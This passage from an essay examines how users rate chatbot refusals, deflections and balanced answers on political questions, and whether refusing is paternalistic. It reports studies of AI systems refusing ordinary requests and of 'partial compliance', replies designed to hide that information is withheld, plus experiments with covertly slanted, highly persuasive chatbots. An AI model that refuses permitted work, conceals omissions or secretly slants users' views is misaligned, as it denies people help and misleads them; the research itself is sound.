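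Pasch doesn't report how many of the prompts were political or examine refusals of political questions separately. A moderation filter flags things like violence, harassment and illegal activity, so it would probably not flag most contested political questions. Refusals of those questions would then probably belong with the group that won 7% of the time.

Chatbot Arena's format probably makes refusals look worse than they would in ordinary use. The site shows a refusal beside another model's attempt at the same task, so users can see what they are missing. Someone using ChatGPT or Claude at home sees only the refusal, and may assume that any other chatbot would have refused too. The site's visitors are also people who enjoy testing models. They can vote for false answers, so a confidently invented registration deadline might easily beat an honest "I don't know".

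### Softer ways of saying no

Randomly assigning refusals removes some of these problems. Zheng, Hu and colleagues did this in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment in which 480 American adults each asked four chatbots two questions apiece and rated the eight replies. The chatbots covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

Participants adopted an assigned motive for each question. For "How do vaccines work?", for example, they played either a medical student or someone writing a speech that falsely called vaccines harmful. In one half of the design, the chatbots answered participants with harmless motives and refused those with harmful ones; in the other half, they did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

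The refusals took four forms. Direct refusals gave no reason, explained refusals gave one, and redirections offered related information instead. The fourth form withheld information without saying so. Zheng and colleagues call it "partial compliance" and define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete".

The table gives the average ratings implied by the paper's regression, on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

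| Reply | Helpful | Satisfied | Would use again | Ethically appropriate | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.51 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

On a seven-point scale, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, a drop 59% smaller. These are very large effects for a scale of that length. Explaining the refusal helped a little. On every measure, users rated full answers best, partial compliance second and direct refusals worst.

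Partial compliance is close to boilerplate or deflection, so the experiment suggests that people rate a vague non-answer well above an honest refusal. That should worry anyone who wants chatbots to be candid. Participants may not have noticed that anything was missing. Partial compliance was designed to conceal that information was being withheld, yet they rated it at least as transparent about the decision on what to disclose (4.41) as the explained refusal (4.25).

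None of the 20 questions was politically contested. The closest was about how inflation affects everyday life, and its harmful motive involved a misleading speech for a political group. Most of the others were innocuous, such as requests for classic jokes or the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing such requests is absurd, so the ratings may exaggerate how much people would mind a chatbot declining to say whom they should vote for.

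Participants also rated how well each reply matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share. This rating was by far the strongest predictor of satisfaction, with an effect size (η², the share of variation a factor accounts for) of 0.73, compared with 0.00 for the motive. Part of the 0.73 must come from asking the two questions back to back, since an irritated participant would give low ratings on both. But if expectations do matter, users might be less dissatisfied with a refusal to give voting advice once they have learned to expect it.

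People who defend refusals can find support in the same data. Participants preferred full answers even when assigned a malicious motive, and the kind of reply affected their ethical judgements far more than the motive did, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. However, the participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in character.

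Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that they rarely used partial compliance. Training may be one reason. Developers often use reward models, programs that score replies in place of human judges, and the ones in this study frequently ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. Some gave a direct refusal the top score when the motive was malicious. Blunt refusals may persist partly because reward models score them higher than people do.

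### Political answers that both sides approve of

The most thorough evidence on political questions comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated chatbot answers on 20 value-based issues, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty and school vouchers. The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

For each issue, the researchers chose one standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and used each participant's answer to place them on a side. They then adapted ten Reddit posts into prompts that ranged from strongly in favour through neutral to strongly against. One neutral prompt was "Should Abortion be legal?" In a charged prompt on deportation, the writer wanted to know whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour.

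Every prompt got eight replies of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. The other three, all written by GPT-5.4, were an argument for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer opened by acknowledging several perspectives, gave each side a short paragraph of equal length, and closed with the trade-offs. Each participant rated one randomly chosen reply on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it.

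Stray and colleagues use the ratings to define neutrality. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' average approval of reply *y* to prompt *x*. A reply is on the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*), if no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference between the sides:

*y*\* = the *y* in *P*(*x*) that minimises |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

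They call this point maximum equal approval. The table shows the averages over all 20 issues and how often each kind of reply was the neutral one.

| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
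| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

Grok's row shows why the definition needs both parts. The two sides' average approval of Grok's default answer differed by only 0.01, the same gap as for the balanced answer. But both sides liked the balanced answer better, so Grok's default isn't on the frontier if these averages are treated as scores for a single question. If equal approval were the only requirement, a reply that everybody disliked equally would qualify, and if being on the frontier were enough, so would the two one-sided arguments, since each got the highest approval from its own side.

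Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with "agree" at 0.75. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating fell a little short of "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

### What balance costs

On average, partisans preferred answers that took their side to balanced ones, but not by much. Conservatives scored balanced answers 0.68, compared with 0.74 for answers that took their side. Liberals scored them 0.69 and 0.75, so the difference was about 8% for each group. When participants rated how fair the reply was, the difference was 2% at most.

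The largest exception was abortion, where the balanced answers lowered conservatives' approval by 26%. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Because the two paragraphs were always the same length, Stray and colleagues conclude that participants objected to seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers were simply wrong and that there weren't two sides to consider. But equal length doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, and GPT-5.4 may have written a weaker case for restricting abortion than abortion opponents would accept.

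The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.4's default and balanced answers, because the same model wrote both. Conservatives' approval was 0.60 for the default answers and 0.68 for the balanced ones, while liberals' approval was 0.72 and 0.69. By switching to balanced answers, OpenAI could have gained more approval among conservatives than it lost among liberals. The balanced answers had an advantage, however, because GPT-5.4 built each one from two full drafts, one for each side.

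Stray and colleagues restrict maximum equal approval as a standard to questions of value, because popular answers can be false. They expect each side to mark down misleading arguments from the other, but they haven't tested this. The standard gives both sides the same weight however many people hold each view. That helps small minorities, but somebody has to decide which views count as sides, and the study assumed two for every issue.

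### Where a refusal would fall

Every reply in PARETO answered the question in some way, so the study found that balanced answers do well but can't show how refusals would score in comparison. Stray and colleagues mention refusal only in passing. They say it might be a valid form of neutrality, but they also give it as an example of a reply that could have no slant and still fall short of maximum approval.

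A rough guess is possible if people react to political refusals as they did in the guardrail experiment. Rescaling those satisfaction scores to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, gives:

| Reply in the guardrail experiment | Satisfaction, rescaled |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.75 |
| Partial compliance | 0.52 |
| Explained refusal | 0.31 |
| Redirection | 0.30 |
| Direct refusal | 0.18 |

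In PARETO, even an argument for the opposing side scored 0.47 or 0.48. If the two scales were comparable, people on both sides would prefer an argument against their own view to a refusal, and would like it about as much as a vague reply.

The scales aren't really comparable, though, since one measured satisfaction and the other approval, and the questions were different. Another difference is that PARETO's participants rated answers to prompts strangers had written, some of which were hostile to the participant's own position. Someone who favours birthright citizenship might be pleased to see a chatbot refuse to help a stranger attack it. A refusal could then produce very different ratings from the two sides instead of annoying them equally, particularly on charged prompts.

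None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to receive a refusal on a contested political question. It would be simple to add a refusal condition using PARETO's published materials. Researchers could answer the same prompts with a direct refusal and a stock reply of about the same length as the existing answers, and have both sides rate them. They could also ask some participants to write their own questions, to test whether people forgive a refusal more easily when somebody else receives it.

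### What people complained about

PARETO contains some evidence on boilerplate, because participants also commented on each reply. Stray and colleagues took each person's comments on the replies they had rated very high or very low and used a language model to sort them by theme. A comment could mention several themes.

| Theme | Default answers | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
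| **Among disliked replies** | | | |
| Generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Failed to answer the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| **Among liked replies** | | | |
| Engaged with a controversial topic | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| Took a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Presented both sides | 29% | 14% | 66% |

Participants complained about boilerplate least often when rating balanced answers. About 0.7% of all ratings of balanced answers called the reply "generic or canned", compared with 1.1% for defaults and 1.7% for one-sided answers. Among disliked replies alone, this complaint was most common for balanced answers, at 18%, but participants disliked just 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of defaults and 14% of one-sided answers. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all ratings (0.04 × 0.18 for balanced answers). False balance came up in about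 0.4% of ratings for both balanced answers and defaults.

These complaints were therefore rare, and the estimates are shaky because they rest on few dislikes and comments. One reply in eight was balanced, which makes roughly 3,700 ratings, about 150 dislikes and fewer than 30 comments about canned wording. The table leaves out people who felt lukewarm about a reply, as many probably would about boilerplate.

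Among people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided, even though it gave the two sides equal space. Psychologists have often found that strong partisans see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. This tendency, known as the hostile media effect, may explain some of these complaints, although the language model could also have misclassified some comments.

PARETO's closest evidence on how users view refusals is their praise for replies that addressed a sensitive question directly instead of refusing. This praise appeared in about one in six positive comments on default and balanced answers, and one in four on one-sided answers. The pattern suggests that users notice and value engagement, and that they credit balanced answers for it as much as default ones. Fewer users praised balanced answers for taking a stance, since those answers didn't take one.

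### Models told to be neutral

The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall have evidence that making a model more ambivalent does not make people like it less, which suggests that users don't dislike hedging as such. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, showed Americans the answers in pairs without naming the models, and collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people.

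The study's main finding, according to Stanford GSB, was that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a leftward lean in nearly every model's answers. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, the new answers contained more ambivalence, participants saw less slant in them, and Republicans' interest in using the models rose modestly.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* describes the result more strongly, saying that the instruction improved users' satisfaction. The researchers' own claim of a modest rise among Republicans is safer to rely on. People who say they might use a chatbot in future also may not do so.

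Even the modest version counts against the view that people dislike all hedging. Most of the questions involved trade-offs between values, such as how much liberty to give up for safety, where an ambivalent answer is reasonable. But the instruction changed at least two things at once, making the answers both more ambivalent and less left-leaning. Republicans may have liked the reduced slant and merely tolerated the ambivalence. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary how much the answers hedge without changing their slant, and vary the slant without changing the hedging.

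PARETO reached a similar result with a more precise measure of political position. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked which party an answer favoured, while Stray and colleagues grouped people by their view on each issue, which matters because most of their participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. In both studies, answers that committed to neither side did well with people who took a side.

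### Two kinds of qualification

These results seem to conflict with the common complaint that chatbots hedge too much. The two are easier to reconcile if we separate hedges that add information about the answer from hedges that replace it.

Suppose someone asks whether raising the minimum wage leads to job losses. A chatbot could reply, "It depends on many factors, and experts hold a range of views," or "Losses are more likely where the new minimum is close to what most local workers already earn, and economists disagree about how large they would be." Both replies are hedged, but the user learns nothing from the first because it would be true whatever happened to jobs. The second could turn out to be wrong, and from it the user learns to check how the new minimum compares with wages in their own town.

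In Chatbot Arena, answers with a disclaimer did far better than refusals, though worse than answers without one. PARETO's balanced answers opened and closed with sentences about perspectives and trade-offs that would be boilerplate on their own, but they had two paragraphs of argument in between, and few people complained. People seem to tolerate, or at least not object to, this kind of wording when it accompanies a real answer, though it irritates them in a non-answer.

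However, a developer can't rely on ratings to tell the two kinds of qualification apart. Partial compliance consists almost entirely of qualification that replaces an answer, and participants rated it in the middle of the scale, below a full answer but well above any reply that openly declined. Training a model on such ratings could therefore teach it to replace refusals with vague replies, which would please users somewhat more without informing them any better.

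### Approval and learning

People can also dislike a reply that affects them more. For *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to look up a topic with ChatGPT in November 2024. They randomly assigned each person one of six topics, three of them controversial (such as immigration) and three not (such as highway infrastructure). Participants had to send at least five messages, and 747 of the conversations were usable.

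Software used the small grammatical words in ChatGPT's replies to estimate their cognitive complexity, meaning how complexly their ideas were organised. Replies on controversial topics were more complex and cited more sources. Participants who received more complex replies rated them less favourably, but afterwards had more positive attitudes to the issue they had looked up.

This evidence would be stronger if Xue and colleagues had assigned complexity at random, but they randomised only the topic. People who asked harder questions may have received more complex replies, and may also have already been harder to please or more interested in the issue. Complexity also isn't the same as hedging. The paper's examples of ChatGPT's complex style include a definite statement introducing statistics on how public opinion about immigration divides by party.

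People can come to feel better about immigration or highways without learning anything new, and they can learn a great deal that makes them feel worse. To measure learning, researchers have to test what people know, as Luettgau and colleagues did in the British trials. Those trials included no refusals, so they can't show whether people also learn least from the replies they like least.

Users' ratings of a direct refusal probably match how much they learn from it, since it contains nothing to learn. For other answers, ratings and learning could diverge. Partisans in PARETO most liked answers that argued their own side, but they are least likely to learn what their opponents think from those answers. Balanced answers, which gave both cases, scored a little lower. Some participants enjoyed being surprised, including one who praised Gemini for showing that a higher minimum wage can also hurt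 people. But among people who liked a reply, only 7% to 9% mentioned new perspectives, whichever kind of answer they had read.

A better test would ask participants, after each reply, to state the other side's strongest argument, which someone from that side would then grade. Boilerplate would presumably not help them do this, even if they found it pleasant, while a balanced answer on abortion might help even if it annoyed many of them.

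Defenders of refusal can therefore fairly say that a company shouldn't stop refusing just because users dislike it. The same reasoning counts against judging political answers by what each user likes, because a model trained on individual approval would be rewarded for taking every user's side. Stray and colleagues' standard removes that incentive by requiring approval from people who disagree with each other. Under this standard, a company could justify refusing a contested question only if both sides liked the refusal at least as much as the best available answer. In PARETO, that answer scored close to 0.7 with each side.

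## Whether declining is paternalistic

Some critics object to refusals on moral grounds, regardless of how users rate them. They argue that a company that won't let its chatbot explain the abortion debate treats adults like children. Developers can reply that they respect people's independence by staying out of their politics. Both arguments appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life and form their own opinions.

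### Paternalism and epistemic paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or failing to do, Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will make Y better off or protect Y from harm.

A doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings usually meets all three conditions. The definition leaves open whether the doctor is wrong to do so.

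Epistemic paternalism means controlling what people learn so that they judge better. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with the example of a judge who keeps some evidence from a jury, such as the defendant's past crimes. Jurors tend to give past crimes too much weight, so they may reach the truth more often without that evidence. *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) defends the practice more broadly. Ahlstrom-Vij argues there that people are prone to bias but overrate their own reasoning, so they see why others need help but not why they need it themselves.

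His definition has three conditions similar to Dworkin's, which Bullock sets out in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*. The act interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, nobody consults them about it, and its purpose, "exclusively or not", is to improve what they know or understand.

The definitions differ on mixed motives. Suppose a company refuses to answer election questions partly to keep users from being misled and partly to avoid bad headlines. The refusal is epistemic paternalism under the "exclusively or not" rule, but Dworkin's "only because" condition excludes it. Dworkin asks whether this condition is too strict.

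### When other sources are a click away

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain the debate over the minimum wage, write an essay in favour of raising it, and recommend a candidate, and the chatbot refuses all three. It isn't obvious that any of these refusals interferes with the user's autonomy.

A judge decides what the jury sees, but when a chatbot declines to answer, the user can still open a search engine. Dworkin counts withholding information from someone as a clear case of interference when that person has a right to it. Patients have a right to their own diagnosis, but it's hard to see why anyone would have a right to a private company's summary of the minimum wage debate. A closer comparison is Dworkin's example of a father who doubts one child's financial sense, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The father's motive is paternalistic, but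 he doesn't seem to interfere with the child's liberty, because the child had no claim on the money.

Refusals interfere more with people who have few other sources. Someone who reads only Spanish and relies on one chatbot for voting information may have no other source. The Blog of the APA (2025) describes a related problem called epistemic domination, in which one party has the power to control the evidence available to another, whether or not it uses that power or means any harm. Authoritarian states have this power partly because they can cut people off from other sources. Chatbot companies don't have that kind of power over users with an open internet connection, but they would come closer to it if a few chatbots with similar rules replaced search engines.

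A deflection can interfere with users more than an open refusal, because users who are openly refused at least know to look elsewhere. A description of Tiananmen Square that leaves out the massacre gives them no reason to look. Dworkin points out that lies make some options harder to take and hide this from the person deceived, and a misleading omission can do the same.

### Consent and motive

The consent condition is the easiest to apply. It requires only that the user hasn't agreed to the interference, and a user who asks a question has rarely agreed to go without an answer. A company could argue that people accept its published limits when they choose its product, but that argument is weak if few users know about the limits or if rival products have the same ones. Letting adults turn off political refusals would be a better way to get their consent.

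Whether a refusal is for the user's own good depends on the company's reasons:

| Reason for refusing | Whom it protects | Paternalistic towards the user? |
|---|---|---|
| The user might absorb a slanted view | The user | Yes |
| The user might get a wrong voting deadline | The user | Yes, about a matter of fact |
| An essay might mislead its readers | Other people | No |
| One system might sway an election | The public | No |
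| A bad answer might cost the company customers | The company | No |

A company that refuses purely to protect its reputation isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't trying to benefit the user. Its fault, if any, is putting its own interests ahead of those of people it has offered to help. Businesses commonly do this, and it's often harmless. It becomes dishonest if the company presents self-protection as concern for the user. When Google restricted election queries in 2024 "out of an abundance of caution", it left unclear whom it meant to protect.

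Refusing to write an essay usually restricts the person who asked for it in order to protect its readers. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism if the people protected would have accepted the risk. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers. A company that refuses to write an ordinary partisan essay for fear of its effect may therefore be paternalistic towards the readers, who can choose whether to read it. By contrast, refusing to write a letter designed to exploit a neighbour's insecurities prevents harm to someone else, because the neighbour hasn't agreed to be manipulated.

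The table applies the three conditions to the three refusals.

| Condition | Explaining a debate | Recommending a vote | Writing a partisan essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Mild for most users, who lose one source of arguments | Doubtful, since the user loses only an opinion | Mild, since the user can still write the essay alone |
| No consent | Usually met | Usually met | Usually met |
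| For the user's own good | Met if the aim is to keep the user from being misled | Met if the aim is to keep the user's judgement independent | Rarely met |

### The critics' argument

The critics' argument applies best to a refusal to explain a debate:

1. Adults are entitled to weigh political arguments and reach their own conclusions.
2. Anyone who withholds those arguments from adults for their own good treats them as unable to weigh them.
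3. A company that has its chatbot refuse to explain a contested question, so that users won't be misled, withholds those arguments for their own good.
4. The company therefore treats its users as unable to do something they are entitled to do.

The first premise comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may restrict a competent adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an earlier essay with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, identifies two arguments in Mill. One is that interference tends to do more harm than good, partly because outsiders know too little about a person's circumstances. The other is that choosing for oneself has value even when the choice is poor. Dworkin thinks the first argument creates only a presumption against paternalism, and that even the second permits some of it. For example, Mill himself would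 not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose all their later choices.

Mill's point about outsiders applies well to chatbots, because a company that withholds an argument from millions of people can't know what each of them has already read. One user may be new to the argument, while another may know it well and want to find the flaw in it. But Mill was writing about interference with people's liberty, and a company that declines to help doesn't force anyone to do anything. His work gives critics a good reason to want chatbots to explain political debates, but it doesn't establish that users have a right to an explanation.

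*Paternalism* (Suber, 1999) gives the second premise some support, describing paternalists as supposing that they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for. But a company may refuse because it distrusts its model. If the model often misstates one side's case, withholding its answer doesn't insult the user, just as a pharmacist who withdraws a faulty batch of medicine isn't questioning the customers' intelligence.

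A company can also believe that users are biased without thinking they are childish. In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, Croce describes a health department that requires doctors to use prediction models so that they don't overestimate their own abilities. Doctors are experts, and the department assumes only that they make a common human mistake.

But unlike a user with a contested question, the doctors and the jury have a correct answer to aim for. The patient has a particular disease, and the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects mistakes about how to achieve one's goals, from strong paternalism, which also overrides the goals themselves. A weak paternalist could try to keep a user from getting the wrong registration deadline. A company that steered the same user away from one side of the abortion debate because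 it considered that side's values mistaken would be a strong paternalist.

Bullock presents a dilemma for anyone who would restrict what people learn for their own good. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it would sometimes justify making people believe falsehoods. A government could, for example, exaggerate the dangers of drugs if this kept people healthier. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why they would justify interfering with a competent adult's inquiry. Ahlstrom-Vij would reply that people often reason better with less information. Even if he is right, a company would need evidence that its particular refusal has this effect, and nobody seems to have shown that a chatbot's refusal to explain the minimum wage improves people's understanding of it.

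It also matters who withholds the information. *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism*, a paper on misinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic, argues that the governments and corporations powerful enough to control information widely seem the least suited to doing so. When a judge excludes evidence, the rules are public and the parties can object and appeal. Chatbot users usually can't appeal a refusal, and the company behind the chatbot has customers to keep and governments to satisfy.

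### How reticence can protect autonomy

The defence of reticence starts from the idea that people can lose autonomy through too much influence as well as too little information. Anthropic raises both concerns, and reticence can address both. Anthropic says a model that refuses to engage with some arguments fails to respect users' independence, but it also trains Claude to believe that influencing users' political views isn't its place.

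Influence from a chatbot is a greater concern than influence from a friend because so many people get advice from the same system. Suppose each voter consults a different friend. Some friends push left and others right, so the average push is zero, with a standard deviation of *σ* from one friend to another. If the friends' biases are independent, the average push across *n* voters has a standard deviation of only

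*σ* / √*n*

Suppose a million voters each get advice from a different friend, and each friend's advice independently shifts the voter's opinion by an amount with a standard deviation of *σ* = 5 points on an opinion scale. The average shift then has a standard deviation of 0.005 points. If a single system drawn from the same distribution shifts all the voters by the same amount, the standard deviation is still 5 points. Real friends aren't independent, since many of them watch the same news, so the difference is smaller in practice. But one update from a company can change the advice that millions of people receive.

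Defenders of declining can also appeal to long-run autonomy. Dworkin notes that restricting people's choices now can sometimes preserve their ability to choose later, as in Mill's example of not letting people sell themselves into slavery. If voters got used to asking a chatbot whom to support, they might lose the habit of working it out for themselves. This worry is reasonable, but the persuasion experiments so far have measured changes in opinion and behaviour, not habits of thought.

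### How persuasive chatbots can be

The best evidence for the defence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

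The human persuaders included the top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after practicing for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

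| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

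Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. The results show what a campaign could do with these models, but not how far an ordinary chatbot shifts someone who asks it to explain a policy. Participants also gave their second rating right after the conversation, so these figures don't show how long the effect lasted.

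The University of Washington experiment with deliberately biased chatbots is older but closer to ordinary use. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Hidden instructions gave the model its slant, and the researchers didn't tell participants about it until the end. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

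| Change in share of the budget | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

The Republicans' change on veterans could be due to chance. The slanted models also often shifted opinions on the obscure subjects, including among people from the opposing party. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, while those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

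Almost half the participants asked the model for its opinion in the budget task, but only about 6% did when learning about the obscure subjects, where most began by asking what the subject was. A rule against giving opinions would therefore have left most of the conversations about obscure subjects unchanged.

Even the neutral model moved both parties' supporters to the left on subjects that liberals tend to favour. It had refused to take a position on 76% of the statements in a political quiz, so refusing to state opinions didn't stop it from influencing people. But the experiment had no group that read about the subjects elsewhere, so people may have liked the policies more just because they had learned what they were.

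These experiments give developers a good reason to keep advocacy and slant out of answers. But none of them compared a balanced explanation with a refusal, so they don't show that people become more independent when a chatbot won't tell them what each side thinks.

### Warnings and other milder means

If the danger is undue influence, a company should ask whether something short of refusing would reduce it. Mill's best-known example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to make sure he knows about the damage, then let him cross. The equivalent for a chatbot is to warn users that an answer may be slanted and then give it. Dworkin doesn't count warnings such as cigarette labels as paternalistic, because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty to smoke.

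DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then tried to persuade each participant of the economists' view over three exchanges, under instructions not to make anything up.

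Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The fourth group read this too, along with facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. Republicans in this group read that he had donated to Joe Biden's re-election effort, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

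| Message | Average drop in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The general warning had no measurable effect. The strongest message reduced the share of participants who completely abandoned their belief from 34.4% to 22.1%, but the model still kept most of its persuasive power.

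These results are discouraging for developers who hope to rely on labels. The general warning, which a company could honestly attach to its product, had no effect. The effective messages told Republicans that the system leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and a company could hardly say both about the same product without misleading at least one group. These messages also did harm by the experiment's own standard, since the model was correcting participants' mistakes, and those who saw the messages kept more of them.

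Less persuasion doesn't necessarily mean more independent judgement. Participants who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits better with people defending their party loyalties than with healthy scepticism.

Shorter answers are another option. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about 50 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it persuaded people no better than the coached debaters. But much of that drop presumably came from giving people less information, and 50 words may not be enough to explain both sides properly.

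The worry about one system advising everyone could also be eased by having several systems that differ. In their paper on neutrality, Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity" and express it as a condition on the replies of different models to the same question *x*:

Var({*M*₁(*x*), …, *Mₙ*(*x*)}) > *k*

The replies have to vary by more than some threshold. This variation helps an individual user only if they consult more than one model, but it makes a single company's slant less likely to move the whole electorate in one direction.

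The simplest alternative to refusing is a balanced answer, which users can check and argue with. A company whose chatbot refuses to explain a debate keeps the chatbot from influencing users on that question, but only by withholding the explanation as well.

### Which of the three refusals are paternalistic

Declining is most convincingly called paternalistic when a company, for users' own good, refuses to explain a contested question. A balanced answer would be less restrictive, and the persuasion experiments don't show that users judge better without one. Still, refusing interferes little with anyone who can easily look elsewhere, so critics should usually accuse the company of condescension rather than of controlling what people think. The complaint is more serious when users depend on the chatbot or when it hides what it has left out.

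The charge of paternalism is much weaker when a model declines to give a registration deadline that it often gets wrong and links to the right page instead. This protects the user from a factual error and helps them do what they set out to do. The user's age also matters. Mill thought that paternalism towards adults needs a special justification, but that with children the burden of proof falls on those who oppose it.

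Refusing to recommend a vote is mostly not paternalistic. A friend who explains the candidates' positions but won't say whom to choose hasn't interfered with anyone's decision, and a company can reasonably do the same. If it refuses because one system could affect an entire election, it is protecting the public rather than the individual voter. Critics can reply that a busy voter might sensibly want to delegate the choice, as people do when they follow a newspaper's endorsement. A company that refuses because it thinks citizens ought to decide for themselves is imposing its own ideal of citizenship on that voter. That motive is paternalistic, though the voter can still get a recommendation elsewhere.

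Refusing to write a partisan essay is rarely paternalistic towards the person who asked, who has usually already made up their mind. It would be paternalistic if the company refused in order to make the user reconsider. More often, the user's better complaint is that the company has denied them help with taking part in politics, or has helped their opponents and not them. The essay's readers may have a complaint about paternalism, though, because a company that refuses to write an ordinary, honest argument on the grounds that it might persuade them is assuming they can't judge it for themselves.
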